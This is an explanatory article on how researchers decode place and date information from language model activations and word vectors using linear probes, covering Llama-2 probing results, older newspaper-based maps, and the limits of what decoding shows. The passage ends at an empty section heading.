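# Geographic and Temporal Maps Decoded from Language Models Trained on Text

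## What it means to read a map out of a language model

Large language models are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next. Their training involves no atlas, but researchers can estimate where a city lies from the numbers a model computes while processing the city's name. A researcher gives the model the name "Cairo", records the several thousand numbers it computes at a chosen stage, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds the products. If the method works, the total is close to 30, Cairo's latitude in degrees north. The same weights, applied to the numbers for "Oslo", should give a total near 60. A second set of weights gives longitude, and a third gives the year in which a historical figure died. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for tens of thousands of names with Meta's Llama-2 models, and the plotted estimates formed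 a recognisable map of the world.

Researchers disagree about what such a plot means. Gurnee and Tegmark took it as evidence that the models learn coherent representations of the real world and not just a large collection of superficial statistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, decoded much of the same information from simple word statistics, and argued that researchers cannot tell the two possibilities apart by decoding alone.

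### From a name to a list of numbers

Before a model processes text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Names of places and people often split into several tokens. Barenholtz tested the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of places and historical figures with the vocabulary of Pythia, a family of openly released research models, and found that 97 percent took more than one token and the median name took three.

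The model starts with one list of numbers per token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, while the largest has lists of 8,192. Each layer revises every list, partly by using the lists of earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Before the first layer, the list for the last token of a name depends on that token alone, and attention then adds information from the rest of the name. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore used the activation at the last token of each name, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name.

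After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Nobody supplies coordinates as a target, but the training text contains many sentences about where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that because any question or remark might follow a name, training favours activations that suit many possible continuations. This is a reason to expect the activation for "Cairo" to contain information about the city's location even when the prompt is only the name.

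### Co-occurrence and static word vectors

Much simpler methods also turn words into lists of numbers. They start from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other in text. Raw counts favour common words, so researchers usually compare the count with what chance would produce:

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ both appear in the same short stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities that each word appears on its own account, whether or not the other does. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Copenhagen" appears in one stretch in 1,000 and "Malmö" in one in 10,000. If the two words were unrelated, they would appear together in one stretch in ten million. If they actually appear together in one in 100,000, they co-occur a hundred times more often than chance, and the logarithm is well above zero.

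These counts reflect geography for ordinary reasons. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) gives this pair as an example, since the cities are in different countries but people write about the bridge between them. Writers also mention places together because the places share a municipality, a development project or a natural disaster.

A static word vector compresses a word's whole pattern of co-occurrence with other words into one fixed list of numbers, commonly 300 of them. Well-known methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn only from co-occurrence, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and simple arithmetic on the vectors can pick out relations between places. In the standard example, which the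 newsletter essay *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* repeats, the vector for "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" is closest to the vector for "Rome".

A static vector is the same in every sentence. "Jordan" has one list of numbers whether the text is about the country, the river or the basketball player, whereas a language model's activation for "Jordan" changes with the words before it. Static vectors are useful for comparison because anything a researcher can decode from them was available in fixed associations between words, without layers or any processing of context.

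### The linear probe

A linear probe is the weighted sum from the opening example: a set of weights, fitted by researchers, that turns an activation into an estimate of some known quantity. The usual fitting method is ridge regression, which Gurnee and Tegmark write as

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

$A$ is a table of activations with one row per name and one column per activation value. $Y$ holds the true answers, such as a column of latitudes and a column of longitudes. $W$ holds the weights, so $AW$ is the table of estimates. The double bars with the small 2s mean "square every entry and add them up". The first term is the total squared error, and the second is the total squared size of the weights, multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. "Arg min" means the weights that make the whole sum smallest,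 and the hat on $\hat{W}$ marks them as the fitted ones. The expression on the right gives these weights directly. In it, $A^\top$ is $A$ with rows and columns swapped, $I$ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse.

Take an invented model whose activations have only two values, and fit a latitude probe to three cities.

| City | Activation | True latitude | Estimate, λ = 0 | Estimate, λ = 1 |
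|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | (1, 5) | 30 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Rome | (3, 3) | 42 | 42 | 40.5 |
| Oslo | (4, 5) | 60 | 60 | 58.5 |

With no penalty, the formula gives weights of 10 and 4, which fit perfectly. For Cairo, 10 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 30. With λ = 1, it gives 9 and 4.5. Each estimate is now off by 1.5 degrees, but the squared weights add up to 101.25 instead of 116. Researchers accept this small error because large weights tend to magnify accidental features of the cities in the table. They choose λ by leaving out parts of the fitting data and checking which value predicts those parts best. Barenholtz's probes also include an intercept, a constant added to every estimate, so the weights only have to account for differences from a baseline.

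### Scoring a probe

The weights were fitted to the three cities in the table, so testing the probe requires a new city. If the invented model's activation for Paris is (4, 3), the ridge weights predict a latitude of 49.5. The true latitude is about 49, and the fitting did not guarantee that the prediction would be this close.

A probe with more weights can more easily memorise the data it is fitted to. If each activation contained three values, a probe could almost always match the latitudes of three cities exactly, even if those latitudes were shuffled among the cities. A probe on the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 weights for each coordinate, so it could fit a few thousand cities perfectly and still be unable to locate any others. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes could memorise, and they score them on names that were not used to fit them.

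The usual score is R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the estimates account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

In this formula $y_i$ is the true value for item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the estimate, and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean every time scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. Rank correlation measures only whether the estimates are in the right order, so it can be high even when R² is low. Suppose a probe places Athens, Paris and Helsinki (38, 49 and 60 degrees north) at 58, 69 and 80. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is correct, but R² is about −4 because every estimate is 20 degrees too far north. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also found a positive correlation with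 a negative R² when they tested their probes on sequences unlike those in the fitting set.

The choice of test items also matters. If the researcher picks test cities at random, many will have nearby cities and others from the same country in the fitting set. A block hold-out is a harder test, in which the researcher leaves an entire country, continent or period out of the fitting set and then checks how well the probe places the omitted items.

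### Decodable, arranged like a map, used

A good score on new items shows that a researcher can decode position from the activations, but not that the activations are themselves arranged like a map or a timeline, or that the model uses such an arrangement to produce its output. Discussions of these results often conflate the three claims.

Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could succeed without any map in the model. A model might have one activation value that is 1 for places in Egypt and 0 for all others, another that does the same for Norway, and so on for every country. A latitude probe would give the Egypt value a weight of about 27 and the Norway value a weight in the low sixties, and would put every place at the centre of its country. The estimates would look like a map, but in the activations Norway would be no closer to Sweden than to Egypt, because every pair of countries would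 be equally far apart. All the geography would be in the probe's weights, which came from the latitudes the researcher supplied. Such a probe would also score very well. Barenholtz took Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places, predicted each place's position using only the average position of its true country, and got an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

Evidence of a map-like arrangement has to come from the activations, not the fitted weights. One approach is to find the directions in which the activations vary most, without using coordinates, and examine the shape the activations form along them. Karkada and colleagues did this for words about time and found the months in a loop and the years along a curve. A block hold-out can also provide evidence, because a probe that relies on country markers has no useful weight for a country absent from the fitting set. Clusters alone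 are weaker evidence. In all six models that Liétard and colleagues compared, cities in the same country had more similar representations than cities in different countries, but that would also be true if the countries were scattered at random.

A decodable property can also be a very small part of what an activation contains. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes recovered phonetic information from the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, but phonetic features accounted for a negligible fraction of the variation in those layers.

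A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses the arrangement, because researchers fit the probe after training and the model's own computation never passes through it. To find out whether a latitude direction matters, they have to intervene by changing the activation while the model runs and observing the output. They might set a component to zero (ablation) or replace the activation for one city with the activation from a prompt about another (activation patching). If the model relies on the direction, its answers about location should change as the altered latitude predicts, and its answers about unrelated matters should mostly stay the same.

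### How the gap between decoding and use became known

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe to examine a network's layers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy came from the probe itself. Their control task gave every word a random part-of-speech tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, while a more flexible, nonlinear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy is therefore little evidence about the network. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can carry information its task does not need. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows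 from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes on one of these networks still identified tense about 83 percent of the time, the same as after training on mixed tenses, where chance was 50 percent. When Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers*, experiments that intervened on networks had given mixed results. In one, using a probe to adjust activations improved a model's grammatical agreement. In another, removing properties that probes could easily decode did not necessarily do much harm.

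Liétard and colleagues applied a similar control to geography by shuffling the coordinates among their cities. Linear probes fitted to the true coordinates had average errors 36 to 56 percent smaller than probes fitted to shuffled ones, depending on the model. This mainly shows that the probes beat guessing, and it is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's. In the part-of-speech task, the same words recur in the test set, so a probe can do well on the control by memorising them. The cities in Liétard and colleagues' test set were not in the fitting set, so memorising shuffled coordinates would not help.

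Later experiments have also found differences between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It reports late-layer activations from which a probe could read the count, although patching them no longer changed the answer, and middle-layer activations that changed the answer when patched, although a probe could not read the count from them. Sharma and colleagues trained small models on nested brackets, a task whose correct computation is known exactly. A probe could decode how many brackets were open at each point, but on the harder versions of the task, ablating the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the one bracket that needed closing reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen connection reduced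 it by about 1 point.

Even so, a model may still use the information when ablating it has no measured effect. When Sharma and colleagues intervened more narrowly, on the inputs to the attention calculation, they found that the same decodable directions helped determine where the model attended.

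## Maps recovered from word counts in newspapers and novels

Researchers recovered maps from text well before large language models were available. Their programs only counted words and compressed the counts, so the maps give an idea of how much geography can be recovered from word co-occurrence alone, and how accurately.

### Fifty American cities

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together". They used the 50 largest cities in the United States, but their list mistakenly included Louisville, Mesa and Colorado Springs instead of Pittsburgh, Toledo and San Juan. They sampled three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* of the mid-1990s.

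Directly counting how often city names appear together works badly on samples of this size. Memphis and Nashville are both in Tennessee, but they might never appear in the same paragraph in a few million words. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore used latent semantic analysis, which compares words by the contexts they appear in, so two words can be rated as similar even if they never appear together.

The method begins with a table that has one row per word and one column per paragraph. For the *New York Times* sample, the table had 53,263 rows and 35,299 columns. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph, adjusted so that words spread evenly through the text, such as "the", carry little weight. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition then splits the table $A$ into three parts:

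$$A = U \Sigma V^\top$$

Each row of $U$ belongs to a word and each row of $V$ to a paragraph. $\Sigma$ is diagonal, and its entries measure how much each dimension contributes to the table. Louwerse and Zwaan kept only the 300 dimensions with the largest values, so each word has a static vector of 300 numbers. This compression lets indirect links between words affect their vectors. Because 300 dimensions are too few to keep every difference between the words' rows in the table, "Memphis" and "Nashville" get more similar vectors if each appears often with "Tennessee".

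To compare two cities, the researchers took the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Length makes no difference, so (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a cosine of 1. A city can therefore be very similar to another that newspapers mention twice as often. Computing the cosine for every pair of cities gave a 50-by-50 table of similarities.

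The last step, multidimensional scaling, turns such a table into a picture. A program converts the similarities into dissimilarities $\delta_{ij}$, places 50 points on a plane, and moves them until the distance between each pair matches its dissimilarity as closely as possible:

$$\|x_i - x_j\| \approx \delta_{ij}$$

The mileage chart in a road atlas could also serve as input. It lists only distances between towns, but very few arrangements of the towns fit all of them. Similarities derived from newspapers fit a flat map much less well than mileages would. Distances on the map accounted for 51 to 62 percent of the variation in the dissimilarities, depending on the newspaper.

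Louwerse and Zwaan then compared the layout with the true coordinates using the correlation coefficient r. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for. They also used bidimensional regression, which shifts, rotates and rescales one map to fit the other as closely as possible and gives a single r for the match.

| Source of the map | r, longitude | r, latitude | r, both together |
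|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Web text, direct counts | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 28 students, averaged | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, but the maps are poor. Squaring the combined figures shows that the best newspaper map accounted for 28 percent of the variation in the cities' positions and the worst for 8 percent. Some of the noise came from the cities' names. "New York" had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with "New Orleans" and 0.46 with "new car", and the method could not tell Washington the city from Washington the state.

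The web text row comes from a check on two weaknesses of the newspaper study. News stories often open with the name of a city and its state, so shared state names could account for much of the similarity. Latent semantic analysis also makes it hard to see which co-occurrences matter. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore counted how often two of the cities appeared within the same four or five consecutive words in a collection drawn from a trillion words of web text. The direct counts used about 250,000 times as much text and gave a map of about the same quality, so neighbouring cities tend to appear together outside newspapers too.

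The students, all from Memphis and its suburbs, marked the 50 cities on a sheet blank except for a square and two axes. They did much better than the newspaper estimates on latitude and longitude taken separately, but the difference on the combined measure was not significant. Louwerse later described the computed estimates as on par with human performance, which is true only of the combined measure. The newspaper maps accounted for 16 to 35 percent of the variation in where the students put the cities, which Louwerse and Zwaan took as a sign that people may learn some geography from language. The overlap is weak evidence for this, because two sets of estimates that both resemble the real map will resemble each other, whatever their sources.

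### Chinese and Arabic books, and Middle-earth

In *The Chinese Route Argument*, Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012) repeated the procedure in Chinese and Arabic. The Chinese collection consisted of books on subjects including history, philosophy and economics, along with some fiction. The combined correlation was 0.57 for 48 of China's largest cities. The Arabic collection, mostly history and fiction, gave 0.53 for 50 cities in the Middle East. To measure chance performance, they paired estimates and cities at random 1,000 times, and the average correlation was 0.13.

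The published positions for the Middle East suggest that much of the correlation came from sorting cities into a few large groups. Mosul and Najaf, which are nearly 500 kilometres apart in Iraq, fall on almost the same spot, and most other Iraqi cities lie close by. Damascus and Medina also nearly coincide, although they are in different countries and about 1,000 kilometres apart. Such a layout can correlate well with the real map even if it contains little information about where each city lies within its group.

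Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, studied Middle-earth, a fictional place that nobody has visited. Co-occurrences of city names in *The Hobbit* and the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy predicted the cities' longitude and latitude on its map. They also had some people read Tolkien's texts and others memorise a map, then asked both groups where the cities were. The two groups gave very similar answers, but the positions computed from the text predicted the readers' answers better than the map-learners'. This is better evidence than the Memphis study that people absorb geography from text, because the researchers controlled which source each person learned from.

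### Relative and absolute position

None of these maps comes with a compass. Multidimensional scaling uses only the distances between points, and distances stay the same when the whole layout slides, turns or flips over. In symbols, for any rotation or reflection $R$ and any shift $t$,

$$\|(R x_i + t) - (R x_j + t)\| = \|x_i - x_j\|$$

The method recovers only the positions of cities relative to each other. Finding their latitude and longitude in degrees requires other information. A map of the United States with north and south reversed, so that Seattle is at the bottom left and Miami at the top right, has the same distances between cities as the usual map and fits the similarities equally well. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged that their method could not distinguish the two. They identified one dimension as longitude because it correlated with the cities' true longitudes.

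Louwerse and colleagues suggested that a reader who knows the location of one Chinese city could use the text to place all the others on a map of the country. With distances alone, one city is not enough, because the layout can still be rotated around it, flipped or resized. A second known city fixes the size and rotation, and a third, out of line with the other two, rules out the mirror image. The outline of the country might help resolve some of these ambiguities.

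Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, tested how much it helps to know some cities' locations. They first tried to improve the maps made from text alone, using the same 50 American cities and three newspapers. Leaving out short documents raised the average correlation to 0.66. Small collections did badly, but about 20,000 documents were enough for a reasonable map. The 0.66 is a best case, because they compared settings by how well the maps matched the true positions of those 50 cities. With other cut-offs for document length, the average fell as low as 0.24.

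They then fixed 49 of the cities at their true coordinates and used the newspaper similarities to place only the fiftieth, repeating this for each city in turn. The best average correlation rose only slightly, to 0.68, but the worst rose from 0.24 to 0.63, so fixing the other cities mainly made the method less sensitive to its settings.

Using many more known places made a larger difference. Recchia and Louwerse collected 1,283 American towns and cities with at least 20,000 people, excluding names that were shared by more than one of them or were also English words. For each of the 50 target cities, they used the web collection from the 2009 study to find the known places that co-occurred with it most strongly compared with chance. They dropped any that were more than 600 miles from the centre of the group and averaged the coordinates of the rest. The correlation with the true positions was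 between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many places they averaged, and the average error in distance was smallest with ten. Louwerse and Zwaan had obtained a correlation of 0.32 from direct counts in the same collection.

The coordinates in these better estimates came from a gazetteer, and the text supplied only a list of places that writers mention along with a city such as Denver. Similarly, a linear probe may estimate a new city's location well only because the text links that city to the right known places.

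Words for directions can fix the axes without any known coordinates. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, used ready-made word vectors in eight European languages and gave each of 25 European capitals a score for "linguistic latitude":

$$\cos(\text{city}, \text{North}) - \cos(\text{city}, \text{South})$$

A capital's linguistic latitude is higher if its vector is closer to the vector for "North" than to the one for "South". Linguistic longitude uses "East" and "West" in the same way. Both scores rose with the true coordinates, so the method recovers direction, but only weakly. True latitude accounted for 24 percent of the variation in linguistic latitude, and true longitude for 10 percent of the variation in linguistic longitude. Twenty degrees of latitude corresponded to a difference of about 0.04 in the score, and converting scores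 into degrees would require some places with known positions.

Gatti and colleagues then asked whether people's judgements follow the distorted map in the word vectors. They showed 43 Italian students pairs of Italian cities and asked which city was further north. The students were faster and more accurate when the cities were further apart in latitude, whether real or linguistic. Real latitude better predicted whether they answered correctly, while linguistic latitude better predicted how quickly they answered. A second experiment, in which 41 students matched city names to a dot on a map, produced the same pattern. The effects on speed were small, with linguistic latitude accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in the first experiment and the two linguistic coordinates for 1 percent in the second. Neither experiment asked students to place a city on a map, so the linguistic result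 is about how quickly they answered.

### Whether the names have to appear together

The newspaper maps could have come from two features of the text. Writers may mention nearby cities together more often, or they may use similar words around them, such as the names of local products or rivers, without mentioning the cities together. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, isolated the first feature by writing the text themselves.

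They drew artificial maps of 20 cities, named A to T, placed at random, in clusters or in a circle. For each map they generated 380 true statements covering every pair of cities. In one version the statements gave directions ("A north_of B"), and in another they gave only "near" or "far". They then built collections of 10,000 statements using either uniform sampling, in which every statement appeared equally often, or distance-based sampling, in which statements about nearby cities appeared more often. The formula printed in the paper would favour distant pairs, but it is probably a misprint, since the results make sense only if nearby pairs were favoured, as described in the text.

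Four standard methods, including latent semantic analysis and GloVe, then processed each collection, and multidimensional scaling turned the results into maps. With distance-based sampling, 23 of the 24 maps matched the originals significantly, many of them almost perfectly. The exception was a circular map, on which latent semantic analysis scored 0.09. Under uniform sampling, 22 of the 24 maps failed to match the originals, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.47. The other two, both of the clustered map, reached 0.77, but at least one of them merged the two clusters.

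The uniform collections contained enough information to draw the map, since a reader could sketch it from statements like "A is north of B" and "B is near C" for every pair. The standard methods couldn't recover it because they give each word one summary of everything it appears with. When every city appears equally often with every other, these summaries are nearly the same and don't preserve which relation went with which city.

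Avery and colleagues showed this by testing a fifth method, which stores every statement separately and compares cities only when queried. It measures the similarity of cities A and B by checking whether they have the same relation to each of the other words in the collection, including a third city C. If A and B are close together and C is distant, both are "far from" C, which raises their similarity. With this method, the maps correlated with the originals at 0.83 or more under either sampling rule.

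Avery and colleagues concluded that the standard methods need place names to co-occur more often when the places are close. Their experiment supports this for a text made up only of city names and relations. That text had no rivers or local products that could have made two cities' contexts alike, so the experiment cannot rule out that the methods also use such shared contexts in newspapers. It does identify two separate sources of geography in text: how often writers mention places together and what they state about them. Karkada and colleagues later worked out mathematically how the first source shapes word vectors. Language models process words in order and in context, so they could in principle use the second source too, and a map decoded from their activations does not by itself show which they used.

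### From word vectors to coordinates

Other researchers skipped the scaling step and fitted a regression from word vectors straight to known facts about places. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used word2vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. Each vector had 1,000 numbers and was learned from 100 billion words of news. They trained a model to predict hundreds of attributes of these places from Freebase, an online database of facts, using 60 percent of the places for training, 20 percent for choosing settings and 20 percent for testing.

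Errors on numerical attributes were measured by rank, so an estimate that would put a country 10 places too high in a list of 100 has an error of 0.10. Latitude and longitude were the best-predicted numerical attributes of countries, with an error of 0.07, against 0.30 for guessing the average. In a list of 250 countries, the model would typically be off by about 18 places instead of 75. The model also did well on telephone calling codes, which follow geography. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly African, and those beginning with 3 or 4 are European. It did worse than guessing on the ISO standard's numerical country codes, which roughly follow the alphabet. This contrast suggests that the regression was picking up something about how people write about countries and could not simply fit any number.

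Ranks can hide large errors in degrees, as *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) later pointed out. In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017) measured distance instead. They fitted a set of word vectors to the real positions of cities with the best linear transformation, and used the remaining deviation to compare sets of vectors. They wanted to grade word vectors against physical facts instead of human opinions about word similarity.

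Liétard and colleagues extended the comparison to language models, using 3,527 cities of at least 100,000 people and 249 countries and territories. They tested Google's BERT and its variant RoBERTa, each in two sizes, and OpenAI's GPT-2. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in missing words, while GPT-2 learns by predicting the next word. They put each name into three short sentences, such as "He lives in X", and averaged the model's activations for the name over the last four layers. For Word2Vec, they used the name's ready-made vector. They fitted a linear probe and a small nonlinear one to a random 80 percent of the places and measured the average error on the other 20 percent.

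| Model | Error for cities, linear probe (km) | Error for cities, nonlinear probe (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT, large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa, large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |

Control probes with shuffled coordinates were off by about 6,900 kilometres (linear) or 8,000 (nonlinear). The best linear result was still off by about the distance from Paris to Cairo. Liétard and colleagues judged the estimates relatively accurate about continents but imprecise within them. Linear errors were larger for countries, at about 4,400 to 5,700 kilometres. A separate classifier was 81 to 87 percent accurate at predicting whether two countries share a border, where chance was 50 percent. Word2Vec scored 85 percent.

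Only the large BERT placed cities better than Word2Vec with a linear probe, and none of the language models did with a nonlinear probe. Processing a name in context therefore added little that a probe could use. The comparison is not quite even, because Word2Vec was trained on about 150 billion words of news and BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Barenholtz later compared static vectors with much larger models on the places that Gurnee and Tegmark used for Llama-2.

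Larger models seemed to do better within each family. With a linear probe, the large BERT was about 700 kilometres more accurate than the small one, and the large RoBERTa was about 460 kilometres more accurate than its smaller version. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* suggests that these probes may have had limited success because the models were small. Each of the large BERT's 24 layers computes 1,024 numbers per token, a quarter as many as a layer of the smallest Llama-2.

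## Reading places and dates from Llama-2 with linear probes

The largest model that Liétard and colleagues tested had about 345 million parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion, used many more places, and added dates. The first version of their paper appeared in October 2023. In the abstract of the 2024 revision, they conclude that such models learn "literal world models". Open models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still reanalyse their data to argue about that conclusion.

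### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places and three lists of people, works and events with dates. The world places came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and included towns, natural features such as lakes, and structures such as bridges. They kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, to leave out obscure ones. The American list also included colleges, counties, cities and zip codes, and covered the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. The New York list came from the city government and included schools, places of worship and public housing.

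The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 from any decade. The works were songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the headlines ran in the *New York Times* from 2010 to 2020. Many titles are generic, so each work's name included its creator, as in "Stephen King's It". All works by one creator were kept together in either the fitting set or the test set, as were all buildings in one complex, such as a university. Otherwise a probe could have dated a test song by its resemblance to a song by the same singer in the fitting set.

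The lists are biased toward English-speaking countries, which English Wikipedia covers more thoroughly. For example, the United Kingdom has many more railway stations on the list than any other country. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province at the end, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not be reading the activation for the state's name. But the state is still in the text, and attention can carry information from "Iowa" to the last token.

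### Scores by model and layer

For each name, they recorded the activation at the last token after every layer and fitted a separate ridge probe to each layer. The table gives R² on test names at 60 percent of each model's depth, about layer 19 of 32 in the smallest model and layer 48 of 80 in the largest.

| List | Names | 7B, linear | 13B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
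| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Larger models did better on every list. The New York list was the hardest, as Gurnee and Tegmark expected because most of its entries are obscure, but the 70B model also showed its largest relative improvement there. They suggested that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

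A probe can have a high R² and still make large errors. Barenholtz closely reproduced the 7B results, with an R² of 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for years of death. The median error for years of death was 95 years, which is small only relative to the nearly three thousand years that the list covers.

The scores rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This fits earlier research on how models retrieve facts, which found that early and middle layers add information about a subject at the last token of its name. Gurnee and Tegmark started from layer 1. Barenholtz also probed the list of numbers for the last token before any layer had changed it. In Llama-2-7B, this gave an R² of about 0.5 for coordinates and 0.31 for year of death, so the last token carries a fair amount of this information before the layers add more.

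To test whether the linear probes were missing information, the researchers also fitted a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. It improved R² by at most about 0.02, and on headlines with the 7B model it did much worse than the linear probe (0.467 against 0.564). They took this as strong evidence that the models represent place and time linearly, or at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

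### What the spelling of a name gives away

Predictors that use only the spelling of a name can also score well on these lists. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name and fitted predictors to those counts, with no language model. Spelling can indicate location. For example, many places whose names begin with "Llan" are in Wales. The predictors reached an R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.33 for New York.

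Garg treats such a score as a floor and asks how much of the remaining range a probe covers. For world places and the 70B model, the share is

$$\frac{0.911 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.77$$

On the world and US lists, the published probes covered between 63 and 77 percent of the range above the floor, so spelling does not explain those results. Spelling may well explain the New York results, where many names contain a borough or a number that helps locate the place. The 7B model's score of 0.219 is below the floor, and the 70B model's 0.359 is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). The improvement from 7B to 70B is therefore poor evidence that a map of the city was forming.

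### Prompts and principal components

The probes worked on names alone. Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name, or hinting that an ambiguous name like City Hall referred to a place in New York, made little or no difference. Ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected. Writing names in capitals lowered them less, probably by interfering with how the early layers combine a name's tokens. For headlines, adding a full stop and probing the activation there improved the scores, which suggests that the model collects information about a sentence at its closing punctuation.

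A probe with thousands of weights can memorise much of its training data, so the researchers also fitted probes with far fewer weights. They gave these probes only the largest few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. With a small number of components, the estimates were already in roughly the right order, but R² rose more slowly as the number of components increased.

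Gurnee and Tegmark inferred that place and time account for enough of the variation to appear among the top dozen components, and that the probe needs more weights to convert the model's layout into degrees or years. A simpler reason a few components were not enough is that the first several mainly separated the types of name on each list. In Barenholtz's reproduction, 300 components of Llama-2-7B did nearly as well as all 4,096 values, with an R² for latitude of 0.86 instead of 0.88. Karkada and colleagues later derived from co-occurrence statistics why a modest number of components can be enough.

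### How country features could imitate a map

Gurnee and Tegmark expected Llama-2 to have a nearly independent yes-or-no feature for each country, so they took seriously the objection that a probe could assemble its map from such features. As a numerical example, suppose an invented model has one value each for Egypt, Italy and Norway, and a latitude probe is fit to six cities with no penalty on the weights.

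| City | Activation (Egypt, Italy, Norway) | True latitude | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aswan | (1, 0, 0) | 24 | 27 |
| Cairo | (1, 0, 0) | 30 | 27 |
| Naples | (0, 1, 0) | 41 | 43 |
| Milan | (0, 1, 0) | 45 | 43 |
| Oslo | (0, 0, 1) | 60 | 65 |
| Tromsø | (0, 0, 1) | 70 | 65 |

The best weights are 27, 43 and 65, the average latitudes of each country's two cities. R² is 0.95, and new cities in the same three countries would also get reasonable estimates. Yet Cairo's activation is as far from Milan's as from Oslo's (√2 in both cases). If the researcher had swapped the latitudes of Egypt and Norway, the probe would have fitted the swapped map just as well.

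Linearity does not rule this out, because the probe in the example is linear. Prompt tests don't help either, since a country feature could be as stable across prompts as a coordinate. The principal components are more informative. With about 200 unrelated country features, the first dozen components could separate only a few countries from the rest, not put them all in order. But broader features, such as one for Europe, could still produce a rough order.

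### Leaving out whole countries and periods

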